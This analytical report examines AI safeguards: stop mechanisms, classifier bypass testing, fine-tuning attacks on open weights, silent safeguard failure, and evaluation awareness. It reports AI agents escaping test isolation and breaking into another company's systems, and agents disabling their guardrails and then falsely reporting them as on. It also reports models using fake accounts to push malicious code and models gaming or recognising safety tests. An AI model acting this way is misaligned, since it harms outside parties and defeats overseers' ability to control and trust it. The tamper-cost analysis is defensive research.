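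The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the halt takes place in the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. The halt is delayed because the servers briefly store the result of each permission check, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The scale of the research helps explain why the company wants this. In one project, 10,000 agents worked together on a single mathematical problem, far more than staff could follow one action at a time.

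The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a program gives the order, and that order can take much longer to come. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞, so most of the delay came after the person had started investigating. OpenAI's software now stops a job automatically when it detects that a research model has reached the internet.

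For less clear-cut alarms, the company can make stopping the default. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would halt a flagged process unless staff could confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under such a rule, the model stops even if the person responsible is asleep or unsure. The September job ran for far more than 30 minutes after its alarm, so software needs to enforce the rule.

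A milder response is to pause the model and ask the user whether it should continue, as OpenAI's monitor for long coding sessions can do. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which a model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The test is encouraging, but it used incidents that the company already knew about when it designed the safeguards.

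Monitoring of this kind takes far more computing than a probe. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's expanded monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. A company under commercial pressure might be tempted to cut that overhead.

### The work that remains for people

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides the best outside evidence that this approach is improving. The institute's testers looked for universal bypasses for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. Bypassing the first took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while bypassing the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The improvement followed the introduction of extra layers, including Anthropic's classifiers, and greater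 efforts to find and fix bypasses quickly.

The institute nevertheless found a universal bypass for every system it had tested. The comparison also covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects, and testers often got past safeguards on other subjects much more easily. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much work the developer put into them, and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

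Seven hours of an expert's time would not deter a well-funded group. The extra time is more useful when the host's staff are also looking for bypasses. An attacker who finds one can share it, and others can then use it in minutes. On a hosted model, the developer can retrain a classifier to block the bypass for every user at once, so the speed of repair matters as much as the difficulty of the original attack.

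Developers are starting to automate the search for weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company ran bounty programmes against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026 and compared the results with those of an automated attacker it had built. In October it announced that the attacker had met the company's goal of matching or exceeding what all the bounty participants could find together. Staff still have to decide which weaknesses matter and where to draw the line in the written list.

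Where they draw the line mostly affects scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' wrongful refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A host can reduce this problem by treating customers differently, as OpenAI does when it offers greater capabilities to security experts and life scientists who have passed its checks. The number of false alarms that staff can handle also limits how strict the software can be.

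### When the software isn't running

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitor was not running at the time. The claim is a hindsight judgement by the company responsible, but it shows how much this kind of protection depends on someone switching it on.

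Sometimes a host has a good reason to switch a safeguard off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Evaluators were deliberately running the models without their cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and a configuration mistake in another company's test environment gave the models access to the internet. In a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 also ran without those safeguards and took unauthorised actions online. Customers used the same weights behind classifiers, but in these tests the models had only their training to restrain them.

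Releasing the weights gives everyone the same choice the evaluators had. A developer could publish a probe alongside the weights. A responsible company might well use it, but anyone planning an attack could leave it out.

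## How long built-in protection lasts once others hold the weights

Once an attacker has a model's weights, only the safeguards built into the model remain, and the developer can't recall, repair or monitor the copy. Nobody can cut the attacker off, so they can try to remove those safeguards as often as they like. A persistent attacker is likely to succeed eventually, even if the chance on each attempt is small. After one success, they can share the altered model with anyone.

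Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues conclude, so a safeguard's value depends on how hard developers have made it to remove. Outside testers have usually found less protection than a method's inventors reported.

### Independent tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) were among the first to check, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They re-tested an early version of TAR, along with RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. They ran the inventors' own attacks five times each, using the inventors' software and changing little except the random order of the data. After three attacks that had reportedly failed or only partly worked against TAR, the model scored above 60% on the biosecurity questions in each attack's best run, close to the unprotected model's score. RepNoise failed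 in much the same way at two of the three training settings. The best run matters more than the average because an attacker can make five attempts as easily as one.

RepNoise also lost much of its effect after a little fine-tuning on harmless text, which suggests that it had hidden the harmful ability rather than removed it. Qi and colleagues drew the same conclusion about TAR from fine-tuning on biology texts, but that evidence is weaker because the supposedly harmless texts included hazardous material.

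Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating on a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't mean the safe is impossible to open, and a buyer knows what the test involved.

Comparing defences was still difficult because every team chose its own attacks and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate a user who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose, and the other seven are malicious. For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied with everything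 but were too damaged to be much use. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The published version of TAR did best among five protected variants of one Llama model, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before tampering, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model.

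The team also built seven published defences itself and tested them on three models.

| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Down from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, no effect on the other two | Large in the published version |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the unprotected model on both chat models tested | Varies |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or more on Llama | MMLU-Pro falls from 38–46% to 7–9% on Llama |

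The SDD defence trains a model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests. The team used the default settings from each defence's original paper, which may not suit every model, but tuning two of the defences to each model barely helped against a full-strength attack. All these results concern refusals, and the study did not test models trained on filtered data.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, score the whole course of an attack instead of its end point:

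$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot\mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

$\mathrm{Safety}(t)$ is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong after $t$ steps, and $\mathrm{Capability}(t)$ is its average score on three general tests. A model whose safeguards last 400 steps scores better than one whose safeguards fail after 50, even if both models end up in the same state. TAR came last of eleven models, at 0.145, against 0.316 for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The measure is a little unfair to TAR, since a model that becomes useless to an attacker has arguably worked as intended, but it is fairer in how it treats the damage to ordinary users.

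More generally, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remain brittle against other, cheaper kinds of tampering.

### Why counting fine-tuning steps misleads

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, but the number of examples per step varies. Casper and colleagues contrast developers' reports of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples with outside tests in which the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. These figures are closer than they look. In the attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues repeated, each step used 32 or 64 examples, so 300 steps used roughly 10,000 to 20,000.

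A more serious problem is that the attacker chooses when to stop. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four models and continued the same attack for longer, at three training speeds. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Even a tiny increase would count, but the average rise was 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale that Hossain's team used. On one Llama model at the highest speed, all six protected versions finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. The defences mostly delayed the attack rather than preventing it, although one kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

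Even a large number of steps may not show that a model lacks the knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time, in simplified form, as

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{t : \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\le\epsilon\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $\mathcal{A}$ the attack, $\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$ the model's error on the dangerous subject after $t$ steps, and $\epsilon$ the error at which the attacker is satisfied. Rosati and colleagues prove that the amount of harmful information in a model can't by itself guarantee a slow recovery, because two sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds.

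They then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models, using a cheap change to the weights that leaves a model's answers the same.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, altered | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, altered | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

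Altering the filtered model removed its apparent resistance on the training questions, and altering the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues call the original result an artifact, but their data don't fully support that. The experiment is a good reason to distrust step counts but weaker evidence that filtering does nothing. On new questions, which test knowledge better than the training questions do, the altered filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. They also ran each attack only three times, for 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000.

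### What it costs to remove a safeguard

Cost is a better measure because it indicates who could afford an attack. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. It then raises the question of how much breaking a safeguard would have to cost today for the safeguard to remain a barrier in three years.

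The essay cites two estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and hardware improves about 1.4-fold a year in performance per dollar. Together they make the work about 4.2 times cheaper each year. If the barrier must stay above a budget $B$ for $T$ years while costs fall by a factor $r$ each year, removing the safeguard today must cost

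$$C = B\,r^{T} = \$10{,}000 \times 4.2^{3} \approx \$740{,}000$$

The essay rounds this to about $700,000. Costs fall about 74-fold over the three years, and the required barrier is about 3,700 times the $200 that *Deep Ignorance* achieved.

The $200 figure is probably too high for the computing alone. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so 305 million tokens and 6.9 billion parameters come to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about nine hours and cost perhaps $20 to $30 to rent. Casper and colleagues also say that attacks of thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars. But none of these figures includes finding the right text, failed attempts or the attacker's time. They also depend on the assumption that a model is dangerous again once it can again pass a multiple-choice test, which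 the essay acknowledges is uncertain.

The 4.2-fold rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch's threefold figure measures how much newer methods reduce the computing developers need to reach a given performance. Someone attacking a model released three years ago has to work with its old design and can use only the improvements that apply to fine-tuning. With hardware progress alone, costs fall about 2.7-fold in three years, and the barrier would have to cost about $27,000 today. That is still 137 times $200, but much closer to achievable than $740,000. The required cost probably lies between these two estimates.

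Algorithmic progress matters more for the ceiling on any safeguard's value, because nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch. The essay's example is Evo2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences that cost an estimated $10 million to train. The essay says that at the 4.2-fold rate, the cost of an equivalent falls below $100,000 in about four years and below $10,000 in about six, but that rate implies a little over three years and a little under five. With hardware progress alone, the cost stays above $100,000 for more than a decade. The practical ceiling may be lower, because an attacker needs only the dangerous part of a model's abilities. It may be close to zero if someone else has already released a comparable model with no safeguard.

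Model size could help the defender. The essay supposes that the cost of removal follows

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

where $C_0$ is the known cost for a model with $N_0$ parameters, $N$ is the size of the new model, and $k$ describes how quickly the cost grows. If a larger model needs the same amount of fine-tuning text, $k$ is about 1, because each token takes proportionally more computing. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, a $10,000 barrier that lasts three years would need these values of $k$:

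| Model size | Hardware progress only | Hardware and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2.8 trillion, the size of Kimi K3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Filtering might therefore provide a real cost barrier for the largest open models without any improvement in the method, but only if progress follows the slower estimate. According to the essay, $k$ is probably below 1 for many safeguards, since larger models learn from fewer examples and can infer more from related material. The essay reports finding no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with size. Early results for refusals are discouraging. Hossain and colleagues found models with 32 and 70 billion parameters about as easy to tamper with as models with 8 billion, and resistance appeared unrelated to size in the smaller models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested.

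The $10,000 target is modest. According to the essay, someone who can pay to make a biological weapon in a laboratory may not be deterred by another $10,000. AI agents could also reduce the skill that tampering requires by helping with the engineering. The arithmetic therefore applies mainly to attackers with little money, and it is no reason to expect built-in safeguards to stop a government or a wealthy group.

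### What a temporary barrier is worth

*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* treats safeguards as a way to gain time for other defences. For biological weapons, it proposes starting with the physical path to harm, such as DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and controlled materials. Controls there depend much less on whether a model is open or how well its safeguards work. A three-year delay could be very valuable if governments used it to put such controls in place. But the delay lasts only until somebody releases an equally capable model without the safeguard, so one careful developer may gain much less time than calculated.

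Another argument for imperfect safeguards is that most people who download a model will never try to remove them. Qi and colleagues say that even a safeguard too weak to stop an attacker can be useful against accidental loss. Hossain's team found some support for this. Under a deliberately weak attack, with few steps and little harmful data, a tuned defence cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that fine-tunes a model on slightly contaminated data.

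This argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because users don't have to do the tampering themselves. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on one public site that people had fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. Restoring filtered knowledge takes more work than removing a refusal, but once one person has done it, others can download the result just as easily.

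### How much risk a release adds

A developer can also argue that releasing a model does little harm if similar ones are already available. OpenAI made the most detailed version of this argument before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the safeguards would fail and asked how dangerous gpt-oss could then become. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version until its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with little loss of ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

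The altered model did slightly better than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and beat the open-weight DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. Extra training for hacking made little difference, and no version completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

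They had not given the rival open models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data were limited and they did not restore the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The result is also specific to 2025. After Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in October 2026, nobody can assume that a tampered open model will be poor at hacking.

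Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds little. If each of ten releases were 5% more capable than the last on some scale, the tenth would be about 63% above the starting point, yet every developer could truthfully say its own step was small. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes the related criticism that judgements of added risk rest on a moving target and on the developer's internal framework. Considering added risk makes sense for a single release, but a fixed limit is also needed.

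Worst-case testing is useful even if one rejects OpenAI's conclusion. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it a necessary step before an open release, because developers have to consider every version that others might make. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting releases is misdirected, because many companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models. It cites an experiment in which less than $0.20 of fine-tuning through OpenAI's service compromised a hosted model's safety training. Hosted models do have this weakness, but a host can screen the customer's data, test the altered model and shut it down. Some attackers will get past those checks, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, but anyone who has downloaded the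 weights can fine-tune them without facing any checks.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights gets the trained refusals but not the classifiers, account bans or staff. Developers of hosted models may also build less protection into the weights because they expect to rely on those other safeguards. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when training gpt-oss, but did not do the same for its hosted model o4-mini. The two models performed about equally well in biology, so the difference in filtering hardly mattered. If a company filtered its open model's training data more thoroughly, a stolen copy of its hosted model could contain dangerous knowledge that the open model lacks.

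Stolen weights may reach far fewer people than released weights, because a thief may keep the copy private. But anyone able to steal a leading company's weights probably has the skill and money to fine-tune them, so a $10,000 barrier would do little to stop them. Theft may also add more risk than release, because companies' best hosted models are usually more capable than any model the thief could download. For hosted models, security against theft therefore matters more than tamper resistance, although filtering would still leave a thief with less to recover.

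## Where unattended safeguards fail without anyone noticing

Safeguards can stop working even when nobody is attacking them, and the people who rely on them may not find out for months. A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests still answers questions about recipes and tax, and the people it helps with dangerous requests have no reason to complain.

### Erosion by harmless fine-tuning

A language model uses the same weights for many purposes. When a company fine-tunes a model on its own customer letters, training may change weights that the model also needs for refusing harmful requests, even if the letters are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning could compromise a model's safety even when users didn't intend it to. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia articles soon undid a safeguard called circuit breaking.

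In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest why some harmless data does much more damage than other harmless data. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models on harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. The models learned to answer those requests but also became more willing to answer harmful ones. The damage grew with the share of such examples, and mixing in ordinary data only partly prevented it. Ordinary harmless data on its own had a fairly modest effect.

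Reading the training data wouldn't reveal the danger. In one comparison, two sets of examples had the same harmless answers, and the original model refused the requests in them about equally often (94% and 91%). The model complied with 5% of harmful requests after training on the first set and 69% after training on the second. Both figures are rough because each comes from a single training run and counts any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

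This matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model because it refuses too much. A hospital might collect the drug-dose questions that its model wrongly refuses, then train the model to answer them. Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of change, but they designed their main data set to have a strong effect. A hospital's own examples would probably have a weaker one.

A company can detect the erosion by repeating the refusal tests after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers and researchers often test only the original model, which makes a safeguard look more durable than it is. A host that offers fine-tuning can test each customer's version and withdraw those that fail. When a company downloads a model and changes it, only that company can test the result, and it may not know that it needs to.

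### Gaps that training never covered

Some safeguards fail from the first day because training never covered a particular topic, language or format. Nothing breaks, so there is no change to notice. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, traced blackmail by a model to a lack of agent tasks in safety training. Filters can have similar gaps. Google DeepMind's simplest probe did badly on very long prompts, which tests on short ones would not have shown.

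An average score can hide a safeguard's failure in one language. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in English and 50% in a language that makes up one-hundredth of the test. Its overall rate is about 1.5%, which looks reassuring, but anyone who makes harmful requests in the second language gets help half the time.

Developers can find such gaps by reporting results separately for each language, topic and format, but only for those they think to include. DeepSeek's test of R1 was half in Chinese and half in English, so it doesn't show how the model responds in Swahili. The operator of a hosted model can also search its records for kinds of request that the tests left out.

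### Filters that are off, bypassed or out of date

An automatic safeguard can fail while the model stays the same. A host may switch off a filter for a test and forget to switch it back on, or add a new product whose traffic doesn't pass through the filter. Filters also go out of date. A probe trained on one version of a model may become unreliable when the host retrains that model. Customers are unlikely to notice these failures, because the service carries on as usual.

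An AI agent can also switch off a safeguard. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT Sol 6.1 had disabled automatic alerts. *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) reports that agents then told researchers the safeguards were still on. Asking an agent whether its safeguards are working is therefore a poor check, particularly if the agent can disable them.

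A faulty setting can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one that let Claude models break into real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have been cut off from the internet. In July, Anthropic announced three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case that was similarly severe or worse.

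The isolation that failed was meant to protect the outside world from a test, not from ordinary customers, but a filter on customer use could fail in the same way if everyone assumed it was on. A program on each test machine that tried to reach an outside address would probably have exposed the mistake before the first test.

Some models may have no such safeguards. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that AI companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. Outsiders who know only the public products could easily assume that the internal models have safeguards too.

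A host can check a filter by regularly sending it a harmless test message that it should block. The message has to take the same route as customers' requests, or it won't reveal traffic that bypasses the filter. The host can also set an alert for when a filter that normally flags thousands of requests a day suddenly flags none, because it has probably stopped working. If OpenAI's central stopping system breaks down, the models' output halts, so the failure quickly becomes obvious.

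### Removal on a private machine

The developer gets no signal when someone removes the refusals from a downloaded model. The altered models that Casper counted in 2025 came to light only because people published them. Nobody can count the copies that people keep private. A developer might learn of one through a leak or a police investigation, but by then the harm may already have happened.

### Harmless requests wrongly refused

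A safeguard also fails when it blocks something harmless. The host records a blocked request, which looks like a success, and the user may give up or go to a competitor.

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were working on. It found one that needed only a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but that meant waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up any special limits on data retention. This is one angry account of one case, but it shows how a wrongful refusal can make people less safe by leaving a security flaw unfixed. In *The safety penalty* (2026), Bianco makes a similar complaint for security teams, who may run into restrictions while responding to a live attack.

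Wrongful refusals can become more common without any announcement. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), users reported that a late-August update to Google's Gemini app made it refuse harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The release notes didn't mention stricter filters. The app's rating on Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. Earlier that month, someone had argued on Google's developer forum that the filters were blocking harmless creative work while missing explicit images. The evidence is weak. The site has no named author and relies heavily on complaints, and an app's rating can fall for many reasons. If the account is right, the public learned about the change from annoyed users.

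App ratings are a crude way to measure wrongful refusals. A host can measure them better by having people review a random sample of blocked requests, or by sending harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's newest classifier system refused about one ordinary query in 2,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million ordinary queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them. The developer of a downloadable model can run similar tests before release, but it never sees the refusals its users get.

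The engineer also remarks that criminals simply use open-weight models with the refusals removed. Honest users who lose patience with mistaken refusals can do the same, but then they lose the useful refusals too.

### When the model recognises the test

Most of these failures would show up in a good test, but a test before release can mislead, partly because its size is limited. A model that passes all 1,000 test cases could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

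Another reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base release decisions partly on tests. Testing before release matters even more for open-weight developers, because they can't fix every copy afterwards. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

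The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), gives two more examples. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

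The 96% figure shows that the question occurred to the model almost every time, not that the model decided it was in a test or behaved differently as a result. It also doesn't measure how often the model asks itself the same question in ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, asking the question would not help the model tell a test from real use.

Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge model scored signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the judge connected those signs to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

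OpenAI has found that models can get into the habit of writing that they are being tested, even without training on safety tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) examines a stage in o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Thinking about how a task will be graded probably helps a model get good grades, so further training of this kind could strengthen the habit.

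Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misbehaved more often when researchers partly suppressed its recognition of tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic report in which a similar intervention caused "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that less awareness of being tested led to more covert harmful behaviour, and more awareness led to less.

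*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, which added one sentence to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in one test environment from 34% to 7%, but lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative because they come from a few days' work.

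But recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. This may also explain the change in Fable 5.2, because the added sentence revealed both that it was in a test and that the test was about behaviour.

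A model's mistaken beliefs about tests can also cause harm outside them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had found a shortcut to the answers in a cybersecurity test. They expected the automatic grader to examine their records and reject those answers, so they attacked the company mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader checked only whether an answer was correct. In the incidents at Anthropic, the models treated real systems as part of an exercise because they had been told they were in a simulation.

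Even an improvement from one model to the next can be hard to interpret. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models noticing the test.

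Testers also can't rely on models to write down their suspicions. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It may have suspected tests less often, or only written about them less often. OpenAI had the same difficulty with o3 in a test about falsifying records. Between the late capability training and release, reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The company can't yet tell whether the model became better behaved or stopped writing down its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, therefore argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals.

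A model that behaves well because it believes someone is watching may stop behaving well when it believes it is alone. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that nobody is recording its actions. A copy running on someone's own computer could conclude the same, often correctly. Training would then have produced a safeguard that seems to work unattended but depends on the model's belief in oversight.

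Building tests from real conversations can make them harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted the misbehaviour in these replies, and the team used the count as a forecast. After the release, they repeated the count on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast had been.

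With this method, the new model suspected a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. When a type of misbehaviour changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. It was worse at predicting exact rates, and overall it did no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. In the worst case, it forecast one kind of cheating at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

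The method works best for a company with its own recent records of real use. Williams and colleagues got useful but weaker forecasts from a public collection of chats, so developers without a hosted service could also try the method. Checking the forecast after release still requires access to real conversations, which the developer of a downloaded model usually doesn't have.

### How often to test

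Engineers have a simple formula for standby equipment, such as an emergency generator, whose faults show only when someone tests it. Suppose hidden faults occur at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, and someone tests the device every $T$ years and immediately repairs any fault. A fault can start at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The share of time during which the device is out of action, $U$, is therefore about

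$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a device develops one hidden fault every ten years, $\lambda$ is 0.1. The device is then out of action about 5% of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 0.4% of the time if it is tested monthly. The approximation is accurate when faults are much rarer than tests.

The same reasoning applies to a filter on a host's servers, although the host would have to estimate the fault rate from its own experience. It also has to allow for faults that its tests can't detect. If tests detect a share $c$ of faults, and the rest remain until the host replaces the whole system after $L$ years, the formula becomes

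$$U \approx \frac{c\,\lambda T}{2} + \frac{(1-c)\,\lambda L}{2}$$

The table shows the results for one fault every ten years and a system that the host replaces after two years.

| Time between tests | Out of action if tests detect every fault | Out of action if tests detect 60% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 7% |
| One month | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| One week | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Running the weaker test weekly instead of monthly makes almost no difference. A host using that test would gain more by testing in extra languages or making the tests harder to recognise.

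A model's weights don't wear out as a generator's parts do. New faults come mostly from changes to the model or its surroundings, such as fine-tuning, a new software tool or a newly discovered attack, so it makes sense to test after every known change as well as on a fixed schedule.

Unattended protection still needs these tests, but the formula's assumption of immediate repair doesn't hold for a released model. The developer can keep testing its own copy of the weights, warn users when it finds a weakness and publish a corrected version. Careful users will switch, but the old copies will not change. With one fault every ten years and no repairs, the chance that the safeguard has failed after $t$ years is $1-e^{-0.1t}$, which is about 39% after five years and 63% after ten, however often anyone tests it.

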